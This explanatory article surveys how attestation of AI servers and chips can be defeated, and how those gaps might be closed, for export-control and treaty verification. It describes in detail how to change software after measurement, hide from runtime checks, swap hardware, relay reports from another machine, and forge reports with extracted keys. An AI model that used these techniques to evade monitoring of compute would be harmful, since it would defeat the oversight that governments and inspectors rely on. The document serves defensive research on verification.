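# How attested hardware can be changed or swapped after it is checked, and what can close the gap

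## What a hardware attestation proves, and when

A hardware attestation is a signed report from a computing device about its identity and the software it has loaded. The signature comes from a key inside the chip, and the chip's maker certifies that key, so a remote party can check the report without trusting whoever runs the machine. Cloud customers use attestations to decide whether to send confidential data to a server. Researchers are asking whether attestations could also help show that owners of AI chips are complying with an export rule or an international agreement.

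An attestation report describes a server at one moment. Suppose an AI server starts with approved software at six in the morning. At nine, an inspector's computer requests an attestation, and the server's report passes every check. At two in the afternoon, the operator loads a different program or swaps one of the GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation) for another. The nine o'clock report's signature and certificates are still valid, but anyone who relies on it at six in the evening knows only what state the server was in that morning. Security papers call this problem "time-of-check to time-of-use", or TOCTOU. A plainer name for the interval is the check-to-use gap.

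### From fused key to verdict

The simplest attestation involves a prover, who owns and runs the hardware, and a verifier, who checks it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines more roles. It was published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. In it, the Attester is the device that produces the evidence, the Verifier appraises that evidence, and a Relying Party acts on the verdict. An Endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to sign truthfully. A Reference Value Provider, also typically the manufacturer, supplies the values that acceptable software should produce. In these terms, the prover is whoever operates the Attester. The distinction between the machine and its owner matters because attestation is supposed to work even when the owner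 is dishonest.

The NVIDIA H100, a data-centre AI chip, makes a good worked example. Much of its design is proprietary, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the process together from patents, open driver code and intercepted traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip. It goes roughly like this:

1. During manufacture NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses on the chip. This key and the unchangeable code that runs first at power-on belong to the root of trust, the small part of the device whose correct behaviour everyone has to assume.
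2. At power-on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware, stage by stage, before running it. This is secure boot, which lets a device start only with approved system software. The chip also takes measurements along the way. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the software or settings changes.
3. The GPU mixes its fused secret with firmware measurements to derive an attestation key, the private key that will sign its reports. The identity key then signs a certificate for the public half.
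4. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked. It uses its own stored copy of the root, since a compromised driver could supply a false one.
5. The verifier obtains the signed report. As *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for the same generation of chips, the report includes a nonce, a fresh random number that stops the prover from replaying an old report.
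6. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of some component, such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the stated driver and firmware versions and compares them with the records. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

An attestation check produces a short result. NVIDIA's documentation page *GPU Claims* lists a true-or-false field for whether the nonce matches and a success-or-fail field for whether the measurements match. Someone then has to act on that result. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind many of the relevant standards, points out that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs attestations where nobody looks. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips are designed to act on the result themselves. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA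 Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the session keys for its protected mode only after the attestation chain validates.

An AI server also has an ordinary processor, which needs its own attestation. In Intel's documented setup for its servers with NVIDIA GPUs, the two verifiers are an Intel service and an NVIDIA service. Saying that the server passed therefore means that two reports passed, and those reports depend on two companies' keys. NVIDIA certifies the GPU's key, publishes the reference values and runs the service that checks the GPU's report against them. A cloud customer may find this convenient, but a rival government might see it as NVIDIA checking its own product.

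### What the register records

Many processors and security chips fold their boot measurements into a special register instead of keeping only a list of separate hashes. Nothing can write a chosen value into this register. Software can only extend it, by the rule

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(x))

where x is the item being measured, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Take a machine that loads firmware F, then a bootloader B (the program that finds and starts the operating system), then the operating system's kernel K. Starting from R₀, a string of zeros:

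- R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ H(F))
- R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(B))
- R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(K))

A verifier that holds the reference hashes of F, B and K can repeat the calculation and compare its result with the R₃ in the report. If the operator has replaced B with another bootloader, R₂ and every later value will be different. No one could feasibly find a later input that returns the register to the expected R₃.

In the afternoon, the operator starts a new program, P. If some component hashes P and adds the result to the register, the register moves to R₄ = H(R₃ ‖ H(P)), and the next attestation will include the new value. If no component does so, the register stays at R₃. Even if the verifier sends a new nonce and gets a new signature, the signed value will still be R₃. The same is true if someone alters the kernel in memory after the bootloader has hashed it. Birkholz and colleagues say that the Trusted Platform Module,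 a security chip found in many computers, does not collect measurements itself and that another component has to supply them.

Each boot stage hashes the next one before handing over control. A compromised bootloader could report a false hash for the kernel, but by then the firmware has already recorded the bootloader's own hash. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, back to the first code in the chain, which nothing has measured and which the verifier has to trust. Code loaded after the last stage that takes measurements also goes unmeasured. Once the machine is running, a compromised kernel could, for example, modify programs, swap shared libraries or change configuration files (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*).

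A measurement can be incomplete even at launch. Gloria Z points to an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which heavily emphasized gaps in what the system measured. Feature flags, environment variables and the arguments passed to a program at start-up can all change what it does. If the hash doesn't include those settings, two launches can behave differently and still produce the same measurement without anyone breaking the cryptography.

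The nonce shows that the device signed the report after the verifier chose the number, but not when the device took the measurements. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may save values at boot and sign them much later. In the example, the server took its measurements at six in the morning and signed them at nine. Somebody relying on the report at six in the evening might think it nine hours old, when the software measurements inside it are twelve hours old. Some systems lengthen the interval further by letting the device keep the verifier's verdict and present it to others. Birkholz and colleagues accept that a device's state can always change straight after it reports. They say the aim is only to make the evidence recent enough for the verifier to accept.

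### Isolation, measured software and custody

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an undated essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, separates three claims that people tend to combine when they call a server "attested", often as though that settled whether it is secure. The claims are that the program runs in isolation, that the device has measured the software, and that a known party holds the hardware and protects it from tampering. The essay is about networks in which strangers run the servers, a situation arguably closer to the problem of a treaty than a well-guarded commercial data centre is.

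A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates to protect code and data, even from the machine's operator. Current versions can protect a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer running inside a physical one) by encrypting its memory, and NVIDIA has extended this protection to its GPUs. Gu and colleagues tested part of this isolation on an H100 by reading the entire 16-megabyte window through which a host computer normally controls the chip. With the protected mode on, 0.02% of the fields returned non-zero values, compared with 7.94% in ordinary mode. That still left 1,042 readable fields, and NVIDIA has not published what they are for.

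Isolation prevents the host from reaching into the protected program after the check. This helps in a cloud, where the protected virtual machine belongs to a customer and the host to someone else. When one party owns both, that party also operates the software inside the virtual machine, so it doesn't need to go through the host. The verifier can then rely only on the measurements, and the operator can still do whatever the measured software allows.

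A hash identifies the measured software but doesn't show that the software is any good. According to the Trusted Computing Group's account, a software hash is meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. An attestation also covers only a particular deployment. Gloria Z observes that the software managing a machine could start a second virtual machine, with a different model or no monitoring, while the first keeps producing perfect reports.

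Chip makers' attestations do not cover custody of the machine. According to Flashbots, a research company that works on blockchain infrastructure, a processor's report certifies the processor model, the version of its low-level code and the state of the software at launch. The report does not give the processor's physical location. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that Intel and AMD both exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as probing a chip or inducing faults in it, from their threat models, so users have to trust the place where the machine is kept. NVIDIA's protected mode has a similar exclusion. The Ritual engineer thinks a valid chain of signatures no longer implies an intact machine, because researchers extracted signing keys from server processors in 2025.

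### When the owner is the attacker

Most commercial buyers can tolerate an attestation that doesn't cover custody of the hardware. They rent from a large company with guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, and their main worry is a rogue administrator. Most of these conditions don't hold in AI governance.

Export control is probably the most immediate use. The United States and allied countries restrict sales of advanced AI chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would report their location, so that an owner could show that nobody had diverted them to a forbidden buyer. The paper also discusses compute reporting, in which a chip keeps a signed count of the work it has done, for rules such as those in the EU's AI Act that apply above a threshold of training computation. Treaty verification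 is the most demanding use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers how states might check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over months, and makes security features built into the chips one of six layers of evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) covers the wider field, sorting 20 hardware mechanisms by function and feasibility. A location reading or an operation count is only as trustworthy as the device that signs it, so doubts about attestation apply to any of these schemes that depend on signed reports.

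Gloria Z offers a rough calculation for a site with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If the operator hides 1% of that capacity, the hidden part reaches 10^24 operations in about 100 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, has proposed a treaty whose strict threshold is 10^24 operations. On those numbers, a check that is correct for 99 of every 100 chips could still miss the violation.

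Chip security has mostly meant protecting users from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that in compliance monitoring the users themselves may be the attackers. A cloud customer wants the attestation of the machine running their program to be truthful, whereas nobody on the premises of a covert training run does. The owner has the hardware for years, can practise on spare units and can choose when to act. Birkholz and colleagues say that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract or modify its keys. That requirement is harder to meet when the owner has a laboratory than when the owner is a phone user.

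How hard the owner will try depends partly on the consequences of being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues. It runs from parties that will spend little and are very afraid of discovery, through parties that will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, to parties that do not care who finds out. The middle case, often called a covert adversary, seems to fit a state that has signed an agreement and plans to break it secretly. The risk of leaving evidence has a real chance of deterring such a party, even where the hardware cannot prevent tampering.

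Suppliers are another risk, because whoever holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports of any measurements they like without having the chip. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the hardware to accept, and expects a state to have leverage over vendors that a dishonest cloud provider would lack. A state whose rival designs the chips may also doubt the root of trust, however carefully its own inspectors check the signatures. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of the on-chip layer, and expect that layer to remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

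Even with sound keys and an honest supplier, a report made at nine in the morning may not describe the machine someone relies on at six in the evening. The software may have changed, through a new program, an update or an alteration in memory that no component fed into the register. The hardware may also have changed. A server's operator can swap a GPU, or modify the equipment around a chip without changing the chip's key or firmware hashes. Or the report may have come from another machine. In a relay, the prover passes the verifier's nonce to a genuine, compliant device elsewhere and returns that device's reply. Checking again with a new nonce doesn't help in this case, because the new report would also come from the wrong machine.

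## Software and firmware changed after the measurement

An attestation can go out of date even if the hardware stays the same. Its hashes describe the software at load time, but the processor executes whatever is in memory, which can change after loading.

### Memory after the hash

In *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (2008), Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues demonstrated the problem on PCs with Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs). They assumed a kernel flaw that gave an attacker limited control of the page tables, which record where in physical memory each program's code and data are. They did not study hardware changes. They loaded and measured a small login program, then altered it in memory so that it accepted wrong passwords. The TPM's record still matched the original program. Once they had undone the alteration, a later check of that memory would have found no sign of it either.

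A TPM can also hold a secret key and release it only while the registers contain the expected values. The altered software would still get the key. Bratus and colleagues write that "any hole in the OS breaks the trust."

The researchers made their changes with a kernel module, an add-on that an administrator can normally load. An outside attacker would need a security flaw to gain administrator privileges, but the owner of an AI server already has them. If the approved software accepts new kernel modules without measuring them, the owner can make the same changes without exploiting a flaw.

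The researchers proposed having the processor monitor measured memory. Its memory management unit, which translates a program's addresses into physical ones, would trap (interrupt) any attempt to overwrite measured code or to point the program at different code, and the TPM would then record the event. One version would hash the program again after each change. The version they built does less work by extending the register with a random number at the first change, which makes every later attestation fail until the machine restarts. The prototype simulated the modified hardware with Xen, a hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines). It detected all three variants of the attack they tried and barely slowed the machine.

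The trap works only for memory that is supposed to stay constant. It doesn't stop an attacker who uses input to make an unaltered program misbehave, or who misuses code already on the machine. The prototype also missed writes from devices that access memory directly, which is how GPUs and network cards normally move data.

### A key that outlived the firmware

Some devices are too small for a TPM. For these the Trusted Computing Group published DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, which builds the measurements into the attestation key. In simplified form,

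k = F(U, H(L₁), H(L₂))

where U is a secret unique to the device, L₁ and L₂ are layers of firmware, and F is a function that derives keys. If someone has changed a layer before the device boots, the device derives a different key and its attestation fails. The H100's attestation key works in a similar way.

*A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber, 2022) showed that malware can persist on a DICE device without failing attestation. The attack assumes that the firmware has a memory-corruption bug and that the attacker has a copy of the firmware, perhaps from a device bought for the purpose. The researchers planted the bug themselves, on a Bluetooth microcontroller. After the attack, the device restarted with altered firmware and still passed attestation. The security of DICE depends on altered firmware never having the right key, but malware that arrives while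 the device is running can obtain the key that the unaltered firmware has already derived, and can keep using it after a restart.

It's unclear how much of this applies to a GPU. The attack relied on the application being able to read the attestation key, on a class of chip that mostly lacks separation between one program's memory and another's. Still, the countermeasures that Hristozov and colleagues compared illustrate the costs of closing this kind of gap:

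| Countermeasure | What it achieves | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update that fixes the bug | The device derives a new key, and failure to use it reveals malware | The bug may stay unknown for a long time |
| Secure boot, plus a timer that lets the verifier force a reset | Altered firmware cannot run after the reset | Needs an extra chip or a trusted execution environment |
| A fresh nonce or counter in the key derivation at each boot | A key kept from an earlier boot stops working | Needs permanent storage, and a restart for each new attestation |
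| Attesting first, then deleting the key | The key is gone before the device accepts network traffic | Needs permanent storage, and a restart for each new attestation |
| Rewriting the firmware in a memory-safe language such as Rust | Removes a common class of bug | Developers must replace existing code |

The researchers favour changing the key at each boot or deleting it early, so each new check requires a restart. A sensor can usually restart without much disruption. A cluster in the middle of a training run would have to stop, restart and reload its work, so its operator could reasonably object to frequent checks.

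### Hiding from a check

Hashing memory again while the machine runs often doesn't solve these problems, and Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, explain why in *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*. They tested a system in which a PC computes a checksum over its own attestation code, starting from the verifier's nonce, and the verifier times the answer. The calculation reads memory millions of times, so even one extra instruction in a forged version repeats millions of times and causes a delay. The system detected forgeries across ten network links, even though they took only 1.7% longer on average.

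A correct and punctual answer shows that the code was intact while the checksum ran. An attacker can step aside for that long and come back. According to Kovah and colleagues, this requires three things:

1. The attacker knows when the measurement is about to start.
2. The attacker has an unmeasured place to hide until it ends.
3. The attacker can reinstall the changes as soon as possible afterwards.

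If the defender removes any one of these, the attack may still work, but the attacker can no longer count on it.

Surprise checks remove the first condition. A hypervisor can freeze a virtual machine and inspect it at times that software inside cannot predict, and a separate card can read the computer's memory without involving the main processor. Surprise is harder to achieve when software checks itself, because an attacker with the same privileges can watch for the check to begin.

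For the second condition, the defender could measure all of memory. However, much of a running machine's memory changes constantly, and no verifier has a list of acceptable values for it. Kovah and colleagues think this approach may need hardware that isolates the memory under inspection.

They concentrated on the third condition and closed several routes by which an attacker could regain control. They then built an attack that used another route, and their own system never detected it. They call measuring every such route one by one a losing game. They suggest staggering checks across several processors, so that an attacker who returns when one check ends may run into another.

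Measurements taken only at boot are easier for an attacker to get around, because the operator decides when to restart the server. An unannounced request from an inspector doesn't help much if the chip returns hashes recorded at the last boot, so the measurement itself has to happen at a time the operator can't predict.

### Settings outside the hash

Even at load time, a measurement covers only what its designers included. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists what goes into each register on its Intel-based confidential virtual machines: the virtual firmware, the firmware's configuration, the bootloader, and the kernel and its command line (the options it receives at start-up). The last register is for user-defined events. A program that starts after the kernel is therefore reflected in the registers only if the user adds it, or if something already measured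 determines which program can run.

The WhatsApp audit found such gaps in a system that millions of people might use. Meta runs AI features such as message summaries inside trusted execution environments, on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, so that its staff cannot read the messages. The auditors therefore treated Meta's engineers as possible attackers, which brings their audit closer to the case of a dishonest owner than most commercial audits.

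Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) describes two high-severity gaps in the measurement. In one, the host computer gave the virtual machine a disk of configuration files that the hash did not cover. One file set environment variables, which are named settings programs read when they start, and an insider could have used them to run extra code with full privileges. The other gap was in ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs during start-up, and the auditors confirmed that a table of their own could write to the virtual machine's memory. An insider could have made either change and still passed attestation.

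Trail of Bits' later account, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), describes how Meta fixed the two gaps in different ways. The system now restricts environment variables to safe characters and checks for dangerous variables. For the ACPI tables, Meta wrote a bootloader that verifies signatures, and tampering with a table now changes the measurement. Measuring an input seems safer than filtering it, since a filter works only if its designers thought of every harmful value. But some inputs, such as a host's network address, differ between machines, and measuring them would give every server its own reference value. Trail of Bits recommends measuring whatever the system loads or treating it as potentially hostile.

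The audit also found that WhatsApp's software accepted the security patch level that the AMD firmware reported about itself, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer level. The software now compares the reported level with a certificate that AMD signs, and enforces a minimum level.

A complete hash also has limited value if outsiders cannot tell what software it represents. Trail of Bits concluded that a single Meta engineer could have put malicious code into the approved image with very little chance of discovery, partly because reviewers could not rebuild the image from its source code. Meta had only partly fixed this by launch. It fully resolved 16 of the audit's 28 findings, and the eight it left alone were minor. Meta hired the auditors and had good reason to want the gaps found. A state with a secret training run would have no such reason, so a treaty's inspectors would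 have to find the gaps themselves, in software that the state may have written.

Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI services, deals with unmeasured inputs by having early, measured software check what comes later. Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* describes the chain:

1. The processor measures the firmware, the kernel and the initrd, a small set of start-up files. The kernel's command line contains the hash of a configuration file.
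2. The boot process compares the configuration file on disk with that hash.
3. The configuration file contains a single root hash for the AI model's weights. The kernel checks every block it reads from the weights' disk against a tree of hashes that leads up to this root.
4. The boot process checks the attestation of each GPU, and abandons the start if one fails.

One hash in the command line fixes the configuration, which in turn fixes the model. Gloria Z describes the first-stage program as effectively extending the launch measurement to run-time conditions. This seems right for the disk, since the kernel checks blocks whenever it reads them. The argument is weaker for memory, because the tree of hashes does not cover weights already loaded. The GPU check also runs during boot, so it has the same gap between check and use as any other boot measurement. Customers can also add writable encrypted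 disks, but Tinfoil leaves these out of the measurement and does not protect them against someone restoring an older copy.

### Locked-down images

A common solution is to include so little in the approved system that there is hardly anything to change. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes an image with an AI inference server and the few components needed to start, attest and monitor it. The image has no remote or interactive login, and the organisation must approve any emergency access separately. Gloria Z would also leave out package managers, which install new software.

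A locked-down image helps a good deal against an owner. On a general-purpose server, the owner can log in and replace a program in minutes. With a locked-down image, the owner has to find and exploit a flaw, and a failed attempt may crash the machine or leave traces. That may be enough to deter an adversary who wants to avoid detection.

The kernel is still there, though. Gloria Z would ideally do without one, but the GPU's driver needs it. Tinfoil uses a cut-down Ubuntu Linux because GPU software depends on broad driver support. *Gramine-TDX* (2024), a research project that built a much smaller kernel for confidential virtual machines, reports that the software usually run inside them has millions of lines of code and several entry points that an untrusted host can reach. It describes completely hardening and verifying that software as "almost impossible". An attacker who exploits a kernel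 flaw can turn off protections that the kernel enforces, probably including Tinfoil's disk checks.

Tinfoil lets anyone rebuild its image byte for byte, which answers the complaint about WhatsApp's image but also gives attackers the exact copy of the software that Hristozov and colleagues had to assume they had. Publishing the image is probably still worthwhile, because an owner who runs it can study it anyway and inspectors need to see it. A machine with a flaw passes every check until verifiers treat its software version as insecure. Gloria Z argues that they should do this for unpatched versions as soon as the flaw becomes public.

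Locked-down images also suit inference better than training. An inference server may run the same program for weeks, but researchers who are training models change their code constantly. Each change would need a new reference value, unless the approved program were flexible enough to run almost anything, in which case its hash would reveal little about the work. The image's hash also doesn't cover any unreported virtual machine running beside it, and it would be the same whether the server was in a guarded rack or on a laboratory bench with its case open.

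## Swapped devices and answers from another machine

A valid attestation shows that someone used a particular private key to sign particular hashes. An inspector who relies on it also assumes that the machine around the chip hasn't changed, that the chip that answered is in the server under inspection, and that the key has never left the chip. An operator can make any of these assumptions false, and the signature, certificates and nonce will still pass.

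### A changed machine with the same key

Suppose a GPU passes its check in the morning, and the operator then sells it to a buyer barred by export rules and puts another GPU in its slot. The morning's report still verifies. If the inspector asks for a new report in the afternoon, the replacement may also pass, since it could be a genuine NVIDIA product with approved firmware. Each GPU has its own identity key, so the inspector could detect the swap by comparing the new certificate with the morning's, but only if they had kept that certificate and not just the verdict.

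A list of certificates doesn't help if the operator keeps the chip and modifies the equipment around it. Researchers have mostly done this with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's processor and its memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses $159 worth of parts and works against server processors with DDR5, the current generation of server memory.

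Trusted execution environments encrypt memory, but the encryption in current designs does not guarantee freshness. The processor can check that data decrypts properly, but not that it is the latest version. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare this to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, in which an old entry still reads correctly if someone blocked the newer one. Their device drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor treats old data as current.

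The researchers demonstrated two consequences on TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. In one, they switched someone else's protected virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored its original state, so that its attestation status never changed. In the other, they started their own virtual machine and obtained a valid report containing the measurement of a different, trusted one. A verifier would see a genuine processor and an approved measurement. The processor signed the value in its records, but the researchers had altered those records in the server's main memory.

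The debug-mode attack threatens cloud customers, while the false measurement matters more for a treaty, because there the machine's owner is the one who wants it to look compliant. Before DDRop, Intel (2025) had pointed to a stronger memory setting, cryptographic integrity, as additional protection against a related kind of interposer attack. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this setting would prevent tampering between virtual machines with different keys, which would rule out the debug-mode attack. It would not stop owners from falsifying the measurement of their own virtual machine.

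Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed, and someone can install it in minutes on a single visit. After that, the attacker needs only software. The researchers also warn that modified memory modules could enter a server during shipping, so the machine would already be compromised at its first check.

### The cuckoo attack

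In a relay, a compliant device elsewhere answers the check in place of the suspect machine. Bryan Parno, a computer security researcher, described this in 2008 in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* and named it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

Parno considered a person who wants to know whether the PC in front of them is safe to use. Malware on the PC forwards the person's challenge to a second computer, which belongs to the attacker and has a genuine Trusted Platform Module and approved software. The reply accurately describes the second computer, but the person thinks it describes the PC in front of them and types in a password.

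A verifier in this position sees exactly what an honest machine would have sent, and nobody has forged a signature or extracted a key. The cryptography ties the answer to a key, but the verifier needs some other way to tie that key to a particular machine. Parno traced the problem to the user not knowing which security chip was in the machine. One remedy Parno discussed was for the manufacturer to print an identifier for the chip's key on the outside of the case.

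That might work for someone who trusts the shop that sold the PC. An inspector could similarly use a list that matches each chip's key to a server, which would stop an operator from using one genuine server to answer for a hundred others. Each chip on the list would have to answer for itself, but it could still do so from anywhere with a network connection. A state that runs AI clusters for declared, permitted work would also have plenty of genuine devices that could answer for the undeclared ones.

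Relays remain a problem in commercial systems. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the kind of encrypted connection web browsers use. A client could check a legitimate server and still encrypt its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented relays. The affected systems include the WhatsApp system that Trail of Bits audited.

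### Keys that have left the chip

An operator who has extracted an attestation key from a chip doesn't need a compliant machine anywhere, because ordinary software can use the key to sign a false report that includes the verifier's latest nonce. The certificates still lead back to the manufacturer's root, because the manufacturer certified the key when it was inside the chip, and a signature made outside the chip looks the same as one made inside it.

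Three attacks published in September and October 2025 used interposers to show how cheaply someone with physical access to a server could reach protected data, including attestation keys. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, then extended it to newer hardware as TEE.fail. KU Leuven researchers built Battering RAM with colleagues at the University of Birmingham. Between them, the attacks affect Intel's SGX, which isolates individual programs; Intel's TDX; and SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX.

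| Attack | Processors affected | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel third-generation Xeon with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted a signing key and forged SGX reports that passed Intel's verification software |
| Battering RAM | Intel third-generation Xeon with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Read and changed memory that SGX protects, which puts attestation keys at risk |
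| TEE.fail | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD Zen 5 EPYC, all with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key and forged SGX and TDX reports |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the Ritual engineer's essay, reports that the WireTap researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes and gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack. The two TEE.fail figures may cover different parts of the work, but the difference hardly matters for an owner who keeps a server for years.

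In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe building their attack equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They cite an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for the equipment, and before these attacks it was reasonable to think that only a well-equipped laboratory could carry one out.

Eavesdroppers can learn useful information from encrypted memory traffic, contrary to what had been assumed. The encryption in these server processors is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same scrambled result, and repetitions can reveal what the data is. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the guarantee when it extended protection to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues say that providing the older guarantees at that scale needs further research.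 They also report that, according to Intel, no update to the processor's microcode (its low-level internal instructions) can change the encryption on existing chips.

The forgeries also worked outside the laboratory's own software. According to the Ritual engineer, the WireTap team demonstrated its attack against four blockchain networks and used a forged attestation to join the test version of one, Secret Network. The network then sent the team a secret that only genuine members should have received. With TEE.fail, the researchers produced a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it verified at "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level. A careful verifier would reject those measurements because they don't match the reference values, but a forger can copy the reference values into the report.

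The results for AMD were less complete, because Chuang and colleagues did not report extracting AMD's attestation key. They did extract signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library running inside a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor. AMD had added a feature to these processors that hides encrypted memory from malicious host software, but not from someone with access to the wires.

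### Another computer's GPU report

The most important finding in TEE.fail for AI chips is that an attacker who controls the Intel attestation can present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Chuang and colleagues used this to break the security of two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection from a trusted execution environment.

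The researchers didn't need to break anything in the NVIDIA chip. The GPU's report identifies a genuine GPU and its firmware, but apparently doesn't reliably identify the computer the GPU is plugged into. The verifier probably has to rely on the software in the protected virtual machine to fetch the report from a GPU in the same server, and it trusts that software because of the processor's attestation. If the processor's report is forged, the GPU report can come from a GPU in any machine.

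None of the three attacks extracted a key from a GPU. The same equipment would be harder to use on a chip like the H100, whose memory is inside the same package as the processor, leaving no slot for an interposer. Schemes that rely on the GPU's own signed reports, such as a count of the operations it has performed, are therefore somewhat less exposed to these attacks. But this doesn't help a verifier who needs to know which server the GPU is in or what software is sending it work.

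Chuang and colleagues say that they could use their extracted key to sign forged attestation data on any processor. A verifier that accepts every certified key might therefore accept any number of imaginary servers after a single extraction. If the verifier expects a different key from each server, the operator has to repeat the extraction, but that may not take long. The site in Gloria Z's calculation has 10,000 GPUs, which would mean 1,250 servers if each had eight GPUs and one attestation key. At 15 minutes per server, one team would need about 13 days of continuous work and ten teams would need less than two, ignoring failures and preparation. Many people would have to open many servers, though, and any of them might talk, so a covert adversary would probably prefer to extract as few keys as possible.

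Someone might also get a key from the manufacturer. The Ritual engineer thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for every processor they ship, but calls this speculative in the essay. If they do, a government with authority over either company could demand a key from it, without anyone touching the server.

### Forgery from the host's own software

Some recent attacks on AMD processors don't require physical access. AMD lets the motherboard's start-up firmware, which the host controls, set up some of the routing inside the processor. A separate security processor, AMD's root of trust, is supposed to catch any harmful settings. In *FABRICKED* (USENIX Security 2026), Schlüter, Wech and Shinde showed that a malicious host could make the security processor start SEV-SNP without its protections properly in place. On a Zen 5 processor, they forged attestation reports and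 ran a victim's virtual machine in debug mode, and none of SEV-SNP's mechanisms detected it. SEV-SNP relies on the security processor's own writes reaching memory, and in this attack they didn't.

AMD acknowledged the flaw and planned to list it in the public CVE catalogue of security vulnerabilities. Some of the same weaknesses soon reappeared in *Mior* (2026), which describes another software-only attack on the processor's internal routing. A malicious host can use it to read and change protected memory or forge valid reports. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) covers both Mior and Skyfall, a further attack that exposes data in AMD's protected virtual machines.

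A different attack reached the secret from which AMD's attestation keys come. AMD had designed these keys so that a thief who exploited old firmware could not pretend to be running new firmware. In simplified form, a processor with root seed S derives the seed for firmware version v as

T_v = H^(255 − v)(S)

where versions run from 0 to 255 and the exponent is the number of times the processor applies the hash function H. Hashing the seed for version 10 once more gives the seed for version 9, but nobody can feasibly work backwards to version 11. If a flaw in version 10 exposes its key, a verifier can shut out the thief by insisting on version 11. The scheme depends on S staying secret, since anyone who has S can derive the key for every version.

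Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract S from a third-generation AMD EPYC (Milan) processor. The attack relied on a firmware flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021 and on fuses that were not properly write-protected. With S, they could forge valid reports for any firmware version. Requiring the latest update does not help, because a forger can claim to have installed it. The verifier would have to stop accepting the affected processors' keys.

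Shen and Qin demonstrated this only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They assumed an attacker who fully controls the host and can install older firmware. In a cloud, that attacker would be a dishonest provider or an intruder with deep access, but anyone who owns a server already has both abilities.

### The vendors' position on physical attacks

AMD counts the host's firmware as untrusted, so Fabricked broke a protection that AMD had promised. But both Intel and AMD say they never promised to stop the interposer attacks. Intel's statement on WireTap and Battering RAM says that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against changed or replayed data. Intel published these limits in 2021 and does not plan to issue a CVE. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position for the newer processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted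 Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and says that AMD plans no mitigations.

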